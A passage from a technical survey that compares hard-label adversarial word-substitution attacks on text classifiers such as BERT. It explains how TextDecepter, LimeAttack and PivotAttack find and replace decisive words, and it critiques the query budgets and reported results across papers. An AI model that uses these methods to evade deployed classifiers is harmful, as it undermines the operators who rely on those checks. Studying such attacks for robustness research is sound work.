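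TextHoaxer did surprisingly poorly on IMDB. With 400 queries, it left 14.1% of the words changed, although Maheshwary and colleagues had reached 6.0% with restoration alone, which should need far fewer queries. The tests used different texts, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the rival attacks did not start with a full restoration. Guo and colleagues write that all hard-label attacks used HLBB's initialisation, but they don't say whether this included restoring words. If only LBA restored words early, part of its lead comes from a technique from 2020.

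The comparison also leaves out *LimeAttack*, a 2023 attack that reportedly beats earlier hard-label attacks at equal query budgets.

### The two components tested separately

Guo and colleagues also tested LBA against BERT on MR, keeping only one of the target function's two factors. The last column gives the share of accepted candidates that BERT misclassified.

| Target function | Perturbation rate | Similarity | Perplexity | Misclassified |
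|---|---|---|---|---|
| quality only | 16.6% | 0.835 | 237 | 21.8% |
| aggressiveness only | 19.6% | 0.828 | 263 | 30.6% |
| both | 14.0% | 0.848 | 209 | 28.8% |

The flip counts help the attacker choose candidates. Out of 30 queries spent on candidates, about nine would find an adversarial text when the attacker uses both quality and aggressiveness, compared with six or seven with quality alone. Quality has the larger effect on the finished text. Leaving it out adds 5.6 percentage points to the perturbation rate, compared with 2.5 for aggressiveness.

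With aggressiveness alone, LBA still changed fewer words than TextHoaxer did with 50 queries (21.6%), so the rest of the cycle, especially restoration, must contribute to the lead. The paper does not include a version that queries every random proposal, so it does not show how much the acceptance rule adds.

The paper gives the budget for this test as 100 queries, but the results for the complete attack exactly match those of the 50-query test. If the two reduced versions did have 100 queries, the table understates the benefit of combining the factors.

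Guo and colleagues did not test LBA on entailment. Its advantage may be smaller there, because an SNLI hypothesis usually has only one or two changed words after restoration. If the attacker listed the positions at that point, there would be almost nothing to compare by flip count. LBA's perturbation rate was 35% below TextHoaxer's on MR's short reviews and 70% below it on IMDB's long ones, which also suggests that its advantage is smaller on shorter texts.

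## Attacks that start from the original text

The hard-label attacks described so far begin with a random adversarial text. Three others begin with the original text and replace words until the class changes. TextFooler also works this way, but it uses confidence scores. Without those scores, the important words are hard to find, because changing one word of the original usually doesn't change the class. All three attacks therefore query the victim model on a damaged version of the text, with whole sentences removed or many words masked. The damage brings the text closer to the decision boundary, where changing a single word can change the class.

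### TextDecepter: querying parts of the text

*TextDecepter* (Saxena, 2020) described the earliest of the three attacks, four months before HLBB. Saxena claimed to be the first to attack text classifiers in the hard-label setting, and Maheshwary and colleagues later made the same claim about their own work.

The attacker first submits each sentence separately to find the supporting sentences, which receive the text's original class, and the opposing sentences, which receive another. Saxena assumes that every sentence contributes a certain amount for or against a class and that these amounts add up, so the opposing sentences joined together should also receive another class. The attacker then adds supporting sentences back to the opposing ones, first one at a time, then in pairs, and so on. A sentence that restores the original class by itself ranks highest in importance, and one that needs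 help from others ranks lower.

Saxena calls the opposing sentences plus some of the supporting ones an *aggregate*. If an aggregate still receives the original class, it does so by a smaller margin than the full text, so a small change is more likely to alter the result. Suppose a review consists of "The plot is thin" (−1.0), "The acting is superb" (+3.0) and "The songs are charming" (+0.8). The model adds these scores, which the attacker can't see, and returns "positive" whenever the total is above zero. Replacing "superb" with "decent" reduces the second sentence to +0.9. The full review stays positive at +0.7, but the aggregate of the first two sentences falls from +2.0 to −0.1 and is no longer classified as positive.

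| Text submitted | With "superb" | With "decent" |
|---|---|---|
| full review | +2.8, positive | +0.7, positive |
| second sentence alone | +3.0, positive | +0.9, positive |
| first and second sentences | +2.0, positive | −0.1, negative |

The attacker can tell that "decent" helps only from the aggregate. They keep it and move on to the third sentence, where changing "charming" to "quaint" may now be enough to flip the label of the whole review.

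Within a sentence, the attacker chooses which words to try replacing first by part of speech. For sentiment classification, the order is adjectives, then verbs and adverbs, then nouns. The attacker prefers a synonym that flips the label of the whole text, then of the sentence alone, then of the aggregate, and breaks ties by semantic similarity. Once the text is adversarial, the attacker restores any original words it can while keeping the text adversarial.

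Ten supporting sentences have 1,023 possible combinations, so the sentence ranking can become very expensive. Saxena's averages were nevertheless moderate:

| Victim model | MR: success, words changed, queries | IMDB: success, words changed, queries |
|---|---|---|
| WordCNN | 75.8%, 12.1%, 133 | 80.6%, 3.1%, 1,369 |
| WordLSTM | 76.6%, 12.2%, 123 | 64.0%, 2.8%, 1,918 |
| BERT | 53.2%, 15.6%, 190 | 65.0%, 2.1%, 1,720 |

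HLBB succeeded far more often than TextDecepter. It reduced BERT's accuracy to 7.4% on MR and 1.1% on IMDB, compared with 42.3% and 30.9% for TextDecepter. But Ye and colleagues later reported that HLBB needed about ten times as many queries on MR and six times as many on IMDB to converge. Saxena did not test TextDecepter on entailment or on tasks with more than two classes.

In one version of the attack, Saxena accepted a synonym only if it changed BERT's label for the full text. BERT's accuracy then fell only to 75.0% on MR and 63.2% on IMDB, or success rates of 17% and 28%. These rates roughly indicate how often a single synonym is enough to fool BERT.

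The large difference on MR is hard to explain, because most of its reviews are a single sentence. For these reviews, the sentence, the aggregate and the full text are identical, so testing all three should add nothing. Yet one of Saxena's examples changes two words in a one-sentence review of *The Lion King*. The program may have split reviews into pieces smaller than sentences, or used a rule the paper leaves out.

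### LimeAttack: fitting a model to masked copies

Zhu and colleagues presented *LimeAttack* at AAAI in 2024. It ranks words with LIME, a general method for explaining a single prediction of a model whose workings are hidden. LIME fits a linear model to that model's outputs on many altered copies of the input.

The attacker makes as many copies of the text as it has words, replaces randomly chosen words in each copy with a mask symbol, and queries the victim model about every copy. The linear model is

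g(v) = θ₀ + Σ θᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if word i is still present and 0 if the attacker has masked it. The attacker chooses the coefficients that minimise

Σ πⱼ(yⱼ − g(vⱼ))² + Ω(θ)

where yⱼ is 1 if copy j keeps the original class and 0 otherwise, πⱼ is the weight of that copy, and Ω penalises the number of non-zero coefficients. The coefficient θᵢ is then the importance of word i.

A classifier labels the review "Clever, touching film" positive, and the label stays the same when any one word is masked, so masking words one at a time gives the attacker no way to rank them. The attacker instead masks two words at a time, which gives three observations, and the original text counts as a fourth. The hidden scores below are invented.

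| Words present | Hidden positive score | Class | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| clever, touching, film | 0.95 | positive | 1 |
| clever | 0.70 | positive | 1 |
| touching | 0.60 | positive | 1 |
| film | 0.40 | negative | 0 |

With equal weights and no penalty, the model fits these answers exactly with an intercept θ₀ of 0.5 and coefficients of 0.5 for "clever", 0.5 for "touching" and −0.5 for "film". The attacker should therefore leave "film" until last. This order is right, but the negative coefficient results from which texts were sampled, since "film" is hardly evidence of a bad review. Adding a fifth observation, "clever film", which the classifier still labels positive, changes the three coefficients to 0.625, 0.375 and −0.375.

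Such instability is likely in practice because a text of n words gives only n copies from which to fit n + 1 coefficients. Without the penalty, many rankings would fit the answers perfectly. If every copy keeps the original class, all the word coefficients are zero and the attacker has used n queries without learning which word to change first.

LIME normally gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. *LimeAttack* uses the weights πⱼ = exp(−d²/σ²) with σ = 25, but its printed formula for the distance d is a cosine, which here lies between 0 and 1. All the weights would therefore lie between 0.998 and 1, so the weighting would have practically no effect unless the code scales the distance first.

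After ranking the words, the attacker runs a *beam search*, which keeps several partly altered texts at once. The attacker tries 50 synonyms for the most important word. If any of them changes the class, the attacker returns the successful text most similar to the original. Otherwise, the attacker keeps about ten texts for the next word. A third are the most similar to the original, a third are the least similar, and the rest are random. In a test with BERT on MR, this mixture succeeded on 39.3% of reviews, compared with 35.8% for keeping only the most similar texts and 31.5% for keeping only the least similar.

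With a budget of 100 queries, the beam has little effect. For an 18-word review, the attack uses 18 queries to rank the words and up to 50 to test substitutes for the first, which can leave as few as 32 for the 500 combinations at the second word. The ranking therefore mainly determines which one or two words the attacker can try to replace.

Zhu and colleagues also counted an attack as successful only if it changed less than 10% of the words, which allows at most one change in a review of 20 words or fewer. The table gives success and perturbation rates against BERT with 100 queries, and includes the best of four random-start attacks (HLBB, TextHoaxer, LeapAttack and TextHacker) for comparison.

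| Dataset | Best random-start attack | LimeAttack |
|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | LeapAttack: 26.1%, 5.8% | 27.8%, 5.7% |
| MR | TextHoaxer: 27.0%, 5.5% | 29.2%, 5.9% |
| AG News | LeapAttack: 13.7%, 2.9% | 14.6%, 2.9% |
| Yahoo Answers | HLBB: 36.3%, 3.6% | 37.4%, 3.8% |
| SNLI | LeapAttack: 28.3%, 8.3% | 29.1%, 8.4% |
| MNLI | LeapAttack: 49.1%, 7.7% | 49.7%, 7.7% |
| MNLI, other genres | LeapAttack: 56.0%, 7.6% | 56.3%, 7.6% |

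LimeAttack had the highest success rate in every test, including those against WordCNN and WordLSTM, but by small margins. Zhu and colleagues ran each attack five times, and LimeAttack's lead over the next-best attack was statistically significant at the 5% level in only five of the 12 combinations of victim model and classification dataset.

Ranking the words helps. With 1,000 queries against BERT, choosing words at random instead reduced the attack's success rate from 39.3% to 30.1% on MR and from 36.5% to 32.1% on SST-2. More sophisticated explanation methods made no real difference at 100 queries.

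With no query limit, LimeAttack did about as well as TextFooler, which uses the classifier's scores, on MR reviews classified by BERT (47.6% compared with 46.5%). But LimeAttack used an average of 821 queries, compared with 51 for TextFooler.

### PivotAttack: finding the words that hold the class in place

*PivotAttack*, which Liang and colleagues posted in March 2026, reverses LIME's question. The attacker looks for a small group of words that keeps the original class in place however the rest of the text changes. Liang and colleagues call this a *pivot set* and compare it to the load-bearing walls of a building. For a set of words S, they define the *retention precision*

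p(S) = the probability that f(z) = f(x)

where z is a copy of the text x that keeps every word in S while the attacker randomly masks others. The attacker wants the smallest S for which

P(p(S) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

with τ = 0.85. The outer probability is there because the attacker can only estimate p(S) from a few copies.

The search is greedy. It starts with an empty set, tries adding each word of the text in turn, and keeps the word that gives the highest retention precision. If that precision is below τ, the attacker adds a second word in the same way. In the paper's example, "shaping one great character interaction throughline", the search first picks "great". Suppose that four out of five copies containing "great" stay positive, which gives an estimated precision of 0.80. This is below τ, so the attacker adds a second word, and "great" with "character" passes the threshold.

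To save queries, Liang and colleagues treat the choice as a *multi-armed bandit* problem, named after a gambler who must find the best of several slot machines. Each candidate set is a machine, and each query about a randomly masked copy is one pull of the lever. The algorithm, KL-LUCB, surrounds each estimate p̂ with a range of plausible values: every q for which

d(p̂, q) < β / N, where d(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

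N is the number of copies tested, and β grows with the number of candidates and rounds. The attacker uses the next queries to test the candidate above τ that looks weakest and the candidate below τ that looks strongest, since these two are the most likely to be on the wrong side of τ.

Before any of this, the attacker randomly masks five copies of the text and gives up if the text's class seems too stable. This check uses δ = 0.85 and β = −ln δ. The lower end of the range is 0.69 if four copies keep their class and 0.97 if all five do. With a cut-off of 0.85, the attacker would give up exactly when all five copies keep their class. This would happen to a third of the texts whose masked copies keep their class 80% of the time.

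KL-LUCB guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the chosen set's retention precision is within ε of the best candidate's. *PivotAttack* sets ε to 0.9 and δ to 0.85, so the precision, which must lie between 0 and 1, is only guaranteed to be within 0.9 of the best with probability at least 0.15. These settings guarantee almost nothing, and the large ε also lets the sampling stop almost immediately.

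The query budget is another constraint. Liang and colleagues allow 80 of the 100 queries for finding pivot words. If each candidate needs its own five copies, the first round on an 18-word review takes 90 queries. The attacker would then rank only single words, as in LimeAttack, and never reach the pairs that are supposed to distinguish PivotAttack. The code may avoid this by sharing copies between candidates.

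The reasoning also has a gap, because a pivot set is *sufficient* for the class but may not be *necessary*, and the attacker needs to replace words that are necessary. In "a superb, hilarious and moving film", any one of the three adjectives might keep the review positive. "Superb" would then be a good pivot set, but replacing it would not change the class while "hilarious" and "moving" remain. Pivot words are the right target only if little else in the text supports its class, which is more common in short texts than in long ones.

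After finding the pivot words, the attacker tries 50 synonyms of each, chooses among them by similarity to the original text, and moves on to the next-ranked words if queries remain.

The table shows success and perturbation rates against BERT with 100 queries. HyGloadAttack (2024), which combines a random start with gradient search and word exchanges, was the strongest of the competing random-start attacks. Amazon is a dataset of product reviews.

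| Dataset | HyGloadAttack | LimeAttack | PivotAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 25.0%, 6.7% | 27.2%, 6.1% | 30.6%, 6.4% |
| MR | 41.3%, 5.7% | 40.1%, 5.8% | 47.5%, 5.9% |
| Amazon | 16.3%, 3.3% | 13.4%, 2.5% | 15.5%, 2.2% |
| Yelp | 9.7%, 2.1% | 7.2%, 2.6% | 9.7%, 1.0% |
| Yahoo Answers | 36.0%, 3.4% | 36.6%, 3.0% | 39.7%, 1.9% |
| SNLI | 25.5%, 8.8% | 25.3%, 8.0% | 25.8%, 7.9% |
| MNLI | 46.5%, 7.7% | 46.4%, 7.2% | 47.7%, 7.7% |
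| MNLI, other genres | 54.0%, 7.5% | 52.3%, 7.2% | 54.8%, 8.0% |

PivotAttack changed very few words on the three datasets of longer texts. On Yelp, it changed 1.0% of the words, which is little more than one word in an average review.

Part of PivotAttack's lead in success rate may come from a looser limit on changes. Its limit is 10% plus the number of remaining queries divided by the text's length, up to a maximum that the paper doesn't give. With 20 queries left on an 18-word review, the formula gives more than 100%, so only the maximum applies. When Liang and colleagues fixed the limit at 10% in attacks on WordLSTM, success fell from 50.6% to 47.2% on MR and from 16.8% to 14.4% on Yelp. LimeAttack reached 48.3% on MR, and TextHacker reached 14.5% on Yelp. If LimeAttack and TextHacker also had to stay below 10%, as in LimeAttack's own test, PivotAttack with the fixed limit had no advantage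 in success rate on either dataset.

The same test partly supports the choice of words. With a random pivot set, success fell to 46.0% on MR and 13.7% on Yelp. Giving up early on stable texts apparently raised the success rate on MR with 300 queries from 47.9% to 49.8%. This is odd because each text has its own budget, so abandoning one can't help another. Perhaps the abandoned texts don't count as failures.

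### Does a random start limit the attack?

*LimeAttack* and *PivotAttack* similarly argue that a random start leads far away from the original text, so the attacker needs many queries to get back. Zhu and colleagues add that a poor start limits how often the attack can succeed.

The second point depends on how many words the attacker may change. The TextHoaxer and LBA tests showed that random synonyms fool BERT on most MR reviews when there is no strict limit. But with 50 queries, LBA's final texts still had 14.0% of their words changed, so a 10% limit would rule out many of them.

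Under such a limit, success depends on whether the random start includes the right positions, because most of these attacks never add new ones later. HLBB's start covers 30% of the positions, so if only one word in a review can flip the class by itself, the start includes that word at most 30% of the time. With two such words, the chance of including at least one rises to 51%, and with ten to 97%. The limit therefore matters for short texts but is much weaker for long ones, which offer more ways to succeed. It also comes more from HLBB's version of the random start than from random starts in general, since TextHacker's version replaces about 80% of the words that have synonyms.

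It is harder to tell whether the random start wastes queries. A yes-or-no answer gives the most information, 1 bit, when both answers are equally likely. If 2% of single substitutions would flip the original text's label, testing one substitution yields only 0.14 bits on average. An attacker who already has a misclassified text close to the boundary gets more evenly split answers. Each answer also shows whether a particular word can go back into the text that the attacker intends to submit.

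A misclassified text doesn't guarantee informative answers, however. If 90% of restorations leave it misclassified, as may happen right after a random start, a query yields only 0.47 bits. Queries are more informative when the text is close to the boundary, on either side. Masked copies and aggregates also get close to it, but they are damaged texts, so the attacker has to assume that the answers carry over to the full text, which restoring a word doesn't require. TextDecepter and LimeAttack assume that contributions add up, and PivotAttack assumes that breaking a sufficient set breaks the prediction.

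Text length also affects the number of queries. LimeAttack needs one query per word before trying its first substitution, or about 215 for an average IMDB review, while HLBB's initialisation and restoration together take roughly 130. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their ranking needs more queries on long texts, and some of their examples show this. For a 36-word question about basketball, LimeAttack used 39 queries to flip WordLSTM's answer by changing "basketball" to "basketballs". HLBB, TextHoaxer and LeapAttack each replaced the same word after six queries. For an 18-word film review, LimeAttack used 53 queries, TextHoaxer 202 and HLBB 2,241, although TextHoaxer and HLBB changed one word and LimeAttack changed two. Some of those queries were probably used to improve texts that already fooled the model.

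Starting from the original text should therefore work better when the text is short, one or two words decide its class, and few changes are allowed. A random start should work better on long texts whose class depends on many words. It also suits an attacker who needs some adversarial text, even a clumsy one, by the time the query budget runs out, because an attack that starts from the original may not find any.

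The table uses Liang and colleagues' results to compare the success rates of the two newer attacks with that of the best random-start attack on each of five victim models (WordCNN, WordLSTM, BERT, DistilBERT and ALBERT, a compact relative of BERT). Each cell gives the range of the difference across the models, in percentage points, at 100 queries. The text lengths are dataset averages, but the SST-2 test used only sentences of more than ten words.

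| Dataset | Average words | LimeAttack's lead | PivotAttack's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 8 | 0.2 to 4.2 | 3.0 to 8.3 |
| MR | 18 | −1.2 to 2.1 | 2.8 to 6.4 |
| Amazon | 79 | −2.9 to −0.3 | −0.8 to 0.2 |
| Yelp | 133 | −2.6 to −0.2 | 0 to 2.3 |
| Yahoo Answers | 151 | 0.2 to 2.0 | 1.5 to 3.7 |

The four sentiment datasets fit the expectation well. PivotAttack is clearly ahead on the short texts and about level on the long ones, while LimeAttack falls behind on the long ones against every model. Yahoo Answers has the longest texts but doesn't follow the pattern. A question's topic may depend on a few words such as "basketball", even in a long answer, and with ten classes a masked copy changes class more easily. The number of decisive words seems to matter more than text length.

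LimeAttack's own results with 1,000 queries show the same pattern. Against BERT, it led by 4.5 points on SST-2 but trailed by 1.2 points on Yahoo Answers, where it had led slightly with 100 queries.

Entailment is an exception in the other direction, since the hypotheses are very short but the leads are still tiny. The 10% limit is a likely reason. If it applies to the hypothesis alone, changing one word in a hypothesis of ten words or fewer breaks the limit. The success rate would then depend largely on how many hypotheses are long enough to attack, which is the same for every method. The perturbation rates on SNLI fit this explanation, because four of the five attacks in LimeAttack's test averaged 8.3%, or one word in twelve.

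An attacker can combine attacks that search in different directions. OASIS, by Chen and colleagues, runs attacks in sequence and can include LimeAttack. It uses a genetic algorithm to search the 210 possible sequences of three attacks, using 100 MR reviews and a local copy of BERT. The sequence it selects need not consist of the three strongest attacks, because strong attacks often succeed on the same texts and a weaker one that searches differently may add more.

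## Query budgets and perturbation rates compared

The table shows how each attack starts and searches, what the attacker keeps between queries, and how many queries per text the attack's own main tests allowed or used. HLBB's figures come instead from the LeapAttack paper, in which Ye and colleagues ran HLBB until it stopped improving.

| Attack | Start | Search rule | Kept between queries | Queries per text |
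|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextDecepter | original text | replaces words sentence by sentence, testing them on parts of the text | ranking of sentences, accepted changes | no limit; averages of 123 to 1,918 |
| HLBB | random | genetic algorithm | 30 candidate texts | no limit; 1,905 to 10,431 |
| TextHoaxer | random | estimated gradient of a loss | one perturbation matrix, best text | 1,000 |
| LeapAttack | random | direction estimated from five synonyms | current and best text | no limit; 750 to 2,908 |
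| PAT | random | synonym just past an estimated boundary | current and best text | no limit; 750 to 3,360 |
| TextHacker | random | local search with recombination | four texts, a weight for every candidate word | 2,000 (500 for entailment) |
| SSPAttack | random | closest working synonym on the anchor's side | current and earlier adversarial texts | not stated |
| HQA-Attack | random | synonym in the direction of rising similarity | current and earlier adversarial texts | 1,000 |
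| LBA | random | random proposals filtered by an acceptance rule | current and best text, flip count per position | 50 to 1,000, by text length |
| LimeAttack | original text | linear ranking of words, then beam search | word ranking, about ten texts | 100 |
| PivotAttack | original text | bandit search for words that hold the class, then substitution | precision estimates for sets of words | 100 |

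Query budgets are hard to compare without knowing the length of the text. A budget of 100 queries allows five per word in an average MR review but less than 0.5 per word in an average IMDB review. A budget of 1,000 allows 4.7 per word on IMDB and 125 per word on an eight-word SNLI hypothesis.

Guo and colleagues base their query budgets on TextFooler's average query count, which is 110 on MR, 255 on AG News, 406 on Yelp and 733 on IMDB. Their smallest budgets are 39% to 55% of these averages, and their largest are 118% to 148%.

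### Different results for the same attack

In the TextHoaxer paper, Ye and colleagues attacked BERT on IMDB with 1,000 queries per review. HLBB changed 5.6% of the words and TextHoaxer changed 5.2%. Guo and colleagues ran the same two attacks on the same dataset with the same budget and measured 18.8% for HLBB and 8.8% for TextHoaxer. In an average review, the two HLBB rates correspond to 12 and 40 changed words.

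For the TextHoaxer test, Ye and colleagues used the 1,000 texts that earlier papers had used, while Guo and colleagues drew 500 of their own for the LBA test. Guo and colleagues also took their victim models from TextAttack, an open-source library of text attacks and trained models, whereas the earlier papers seem to have shared another set. In the LeapAttack paper, Ye and colleagues write that their models came from Maheshwary and colleagues, and the after-attack accuracies they report there match those in the TextHoaxer paper on every dataset. The success rates also differ, at 99.9% in the TextHoaxer test and 93.3% in the LBA test.

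The choice of texts is unlikely to matter much if both groups sampled the test set fairly. Even if the perturbation rate had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points across reviews, the average over 500 reviews would have a standard error of 15 / √500, or about 0.7 points.

Guo and colleagues count the queries used for initialisation, and Ye and colleagues don't say whether they do. This difference can't account for much of the gap either. Initialisation and restoration take roughly 130 queries on an average IMDB review. In the LBA test, raising the budget from 700 to 1,000 queries lowered TextHoaxer's perturbation rate from 10.0% to 8.8% and HLBB's from 19.9% to 18.8%. At that pace, 130 more queries would lower the rate by about half a percentage point.

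A limit on changed words is an unlikely explanation. Neither paper mentions one, and with a success rate of 99.9%, Ye and colleagues could have discarded almost no texts.

The victim model is a more likely explanation, at least for TextHoaxer. The table compares perturbation rates on IMDB at 1,000 queries for three victim models. The first figure in each cell comes from the TextHoaxer paper for HLBB and TextHoaxer, and from the HQA-Attack paper by Liu and colleagues for the other two attacks. The second figure comes from the LBA test.

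| Attack | BERT | WordCNN | WordLSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLBB | 5.6% / 18.8% | 4.5% / 10.8% | 4.5% / 14.3% |
| TextHoaxer | 5.2% / 8.8% | 4.3% / 4.3% | 4.2% / 3.4% |
| LeapAttack | 5.0% / 9.3% | 3.9% / 2.9% | 4.0% / 2.7% |
| HQA-Attack | 3.6% / 10.1% | 3.3% / 2.4% | 3.2% / 2.2% |

In the LBA test, the last three attacks did at least as well against WordCNN and WordLSTM as in the earlier tests, but much worse against BERT. A general difference in counting queries or choosing texts should have affected all three victim models, so the BERT model from TextAttack was probably harder to fool than the one in the earlier papers. The lower success rate against it also suggests this.

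Changing the victim model can have an effect this large. In Liu and colleagues' attacks on IMDB, TextHoaxer's perturbation rate was 5.2% against BERT, 6.5% against T5 and 10.2% against DeBERTa, while HQA-Attack's was 3.6%, 6.1% and 10.0%. They used 500 reviews for the newer models instead of 1,000, but by the estimate above this should matter little.

HLBB needs another explanation, because its perturbation rate was at least twice as high in the LBA test against all three models. Its 18.8% against BERT is close to the 20.1% that Maheshwary and colleagues measured straight after initialisation, and far above the 6.0% they reached with restoration alone. As already suspected, the LBA test may have skipped or only partly carried out restoration at the start. That could explain the higher rate, but it remains a guess. Different synonym sets could also contribute, but Guo and colleagues don't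 give the size of theirs.

LeapAttack's perturbation rates on MR differ between papers, and the victim model can't explain the difference. The attack changed 14.6% of the words with 1,000 queries in the HQA-Attack paper but only 10.4% with 750 queries in the LeapAttack paper. The HQA-Attack paper took its model parameters from the earlier papers and also used 50 synonyms per word, so these two tests must differ in something the papers don't describe, such as the code or the starting texts. Guo and colleagues measured almost the same rate as the HQA-Attack paper, 14.7%, with only 150 queries.

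### Copied figures and incompatible similarity scores

The perturbation rates that Liu and colleagues report for HLBB and TextHoaxer against BERT match those of Ye and colleagues to three decimal places on all eight test sets. On MR, for example, both papers report 14.532% and 11.905%. Random searches rarely agree so closely unless they use the same code and random seed, so one paper probably copied the figures from the other. If Liu and colleagues copied them, HQA-Attack may not have started from the same adversarial texts as the two attacks it was compared with.

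At least one of these figures is wrong. For WordCNN on IMDB, Liu and colleagues' table repeats the WordLSTM results for HLBB and TextHoaxer. It lists TextHoaxer's similarity as 0.888, whereas Ye and colleagues reported 0.901. The error makes LeapAttack the second-best attack in that column, 3.4 points behind HQA-Attack. With the original figure, TextHoaxer is second, 3.0 points behind HQA-Attack.

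Similarity scores are even less comparable between papers than perturbation rates. In TextHoaxer's own paper, its texts against BERT on IMDB had a similarity of 0.847 with 5.2% of the words changed. In the LBA test, they had a similarity of 0.945 with 8.8% changed. The more heavily altered texts received the higher score, although both groups used the Universal Sentence Encoder. The formulas may differ. Guo and colleagues describe the score as a cosine, while Ye and colleagues say only that it lies between 0 and 1. Some measures convert the cosine to an angle in radians and subtract it from one, which turns a cosine of 0.95 into 0.68. Different versions of the encoder could also produce different scores. A text with a similarity of 0.85 in one paper may therefore be worse than a text with 0.80 in another.

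### How a limit on changes affects the results

Some papers count an attack as failed if it changes too many words. This lowers the success rate and also the perturbation rate, because the average no longer includes the most heavily altered texts.

Suppose an attack finds adversarial versions of ten 20-word reviews, with 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 7 and 9 words changed. The table applies the limits from five sets of tests to these ten texts.

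| Limit on changed words | Tests with this limit | Success rate | Perturbation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| none mentioned | TextHoaxer, LBA | 100% | 17.5% |
| at most 25% | HLBB | 80% | 11.9% |
| below 25% | TextHacker | 70% | 10.0% |
| at most 10% | OASIS | 50% | 7.0% |
| below 10% | LimeAttack | 30% | 5.0% |

OASIS also requires a similarity of at least 0.9, which would exclude more texts. The two perturbation limits differ on short reviews too. Each changed word in a 20-word review adds five percentage points, so two changes make exactly 10%, which is allowed by OASIS's limit of "at most 10%" but not by LimeAttack's limit of "below 10%".

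Published results for HLBB differ in the same way. Against BERT on MR with 100 queries, it succeeded on 93.6% of the reviews in the LBA test and changed 27.2% of the words. In *PivotAttack*, it succeeded on 36.6% and changed 5.3% of the words, or about one per review. The low perturbation rate suggests that this second test excluded heavily altered texts for every attack.

The two kinds of test also favour different attacks. In the LBA test, the shared start fixes the success rate, so the attacks can differ only in how much of the text they change. With 100 queries, HLBB's perturbation rate of 27.2% was far worse than TextHoaxer's 16.9% and LeapAttack's 17.0%. In *PivotAttack*, all eight attacks changed between 4.9% and 6.2% of the words, so success rate is the main way to compare them. HLBB's success rate of 36.6% was close to TextHoaxer's 37.0% and LeapAttack's 37.6%.

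A likely reason is that a strict limit counts only the easy texts, which one well-chosen substitution can flip. HLBB may handle these about as well as the other attacks but do much worse on hard texts, which raise its average when there is no limit.

Tests with similar limits can produce different success rates. In the LimeAttack paper, TextHoaxer succeeded on 27.0% of MR reviews against BERT with 100 queries, and LimeAttack succeeded on 29.2%. *PivotAttack* reports 37.0% and 40.1% for the same two attacks. LimeAttack's results on SST-2 were almost the same in both papers (27.8% and 27.2%), so perhaps only the MR model or the sample of reviews differed. LimeAttack did better than TextHoaxer on MR in both papers. However, PivotAttack's 47.5% should be compared with the 40.1% measured in the same paper, since using the earlier 29.2% would more than double its lead.

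### Success and closeness to the original

In a test by Guo and colleagues with 50 queries per MR review, the random start succeeds on 90.7% of the reviews, while TextFooler, which uses the classifier's scores, succeeds on 13.7%. But TextFooler changes fewer words in its successful texts, at 11.4%, compared with 14.0% for LBA, 21.6% for TextHoaxer, 25.2% for HQA-Attack and 31.0% for HLBB.

More queries have opposite effects on the two kinds of attack:

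| MR, BERT | 50 queries | 100 queries | 150 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler, success rate | 13.7% | 51.9% | 73.2% |
| TextFooler, perturbation rate | 11.4% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| Random start, success rate | 90.7% | 93.6% | 94.6% |
| HQA-Attack, perturbation rate | 25.2% | 16.2% | 14.4% |
| LBA, perturbation rate | 14.0% | 12.4% | 12.1% |

TextFooler stops when the class changes, so additional queries allow it to succeed on harder reviews, which need more changes. Its perturbation rate rises as a result, and judged by that rate alone, the attack would seem to get worse with more queries even though it is more effective. An attack with a random start has usually succeeded already and uses additional queries to undo changes, which lowers its perturbation rate.

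A fairer measure is the share of all correctly classified texts for which the attack finds an adversarial version within a given limit. The averages sometimes allow a lower bound on this share. If LBA's texts have 14.0% of their words changed on average, at most 14.0 / 25 = 56% of them can have 25% or more changed, since otherwise the average would be higher. At least 44% must be below 25%. LBA succeeds on 90.7% of the reviews, so it stays below the limit on at least

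0.44 × 90.7% = 40%

of them. TextFooler can't exceed its total success rate of 13.7%, so with 50 queries LBA is clearly the better attack under a 25% limit. Under a 10% limit, the averages don't settle the question, because they don't show how many of LBA's texts have only one changed word.

The random start succeeds more often with a larger budget. Its success rate rose from 90.7% at 50 queries to 94.6% at 150 on MR, and from 87.3% at 400 queries to 93.3% at 1,000 on IMDB. HLBB's single pass needs only about six queries for an average MR review, and even a pass over all 20 words would take only 20, so Guo and colleagues probably let the attacker try again after a failed pass. Because the success rate is higher at larger budgets, the averages there include additional texts, which are probably harder, and may understate how much the attacks improve.

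### Budget, text length and victim model

The ranking of the attacks changes with the query budget. The table gives perturbation rates against BERT from Guo and colleagues' tests, with each dataset's three budgets in increasing order.

| Dataset | Queries | TextHoaxer | LeapAttack | HQA-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR | 50, 100, 150 | 21.6%, 16.9%, 15.8% | 23.6%, 17.0%, 14.7% | 25.2%, 16.2%, 14.4% |
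| AG News | 100, 200, 300 | 25.4%, 18.1%, 17.7% | 31.8%, 18.9%, 15.8% | 33.7%, 19.6%, 14.9% |
| Yelp | 200, 400, 600 | 17.2%, 13.7%, 11.3% | 23.0%, 17.0%, 12.6% | 23.7%, 16.7%, 12.9% |
| IMDB | 400, 700, 1,000 | 14.1%, 10.0%, 8.8% | 19.9%, 10.9%, 9.3% | 17.9%, 14.0%, 10.1% |

TextHoaxer has the lowest perturbation rate of the three at the smallest budget on every dataset. As the budget grows, HQA-Attack goes from last to first on MR and AG News, but it is still last on Yelp and IMDB at the largest budget. The lead on MR at 150 queries is small, though. The difference between 14.4% and 14.7% is about one changed word in 20 reviews, and Guo and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between runs.

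TextHoaxer seems to improve quickly at first and then slow down. On AG News, it gained only 0.4 points between 200 and 300 queries, while HQA-Attack gained 4.8. HQA-Attack uses many queries at the start, because the number needed for its restoration stage can grow with the square of the number of changed words. A random start changes more words in a long text, so this stage can use most of the budget before the search for better synonyms begins. At the largest budget, an average MR or AG News text gets at least seven queries per word, while an average Yelp or IMDB text gets fewer than five.

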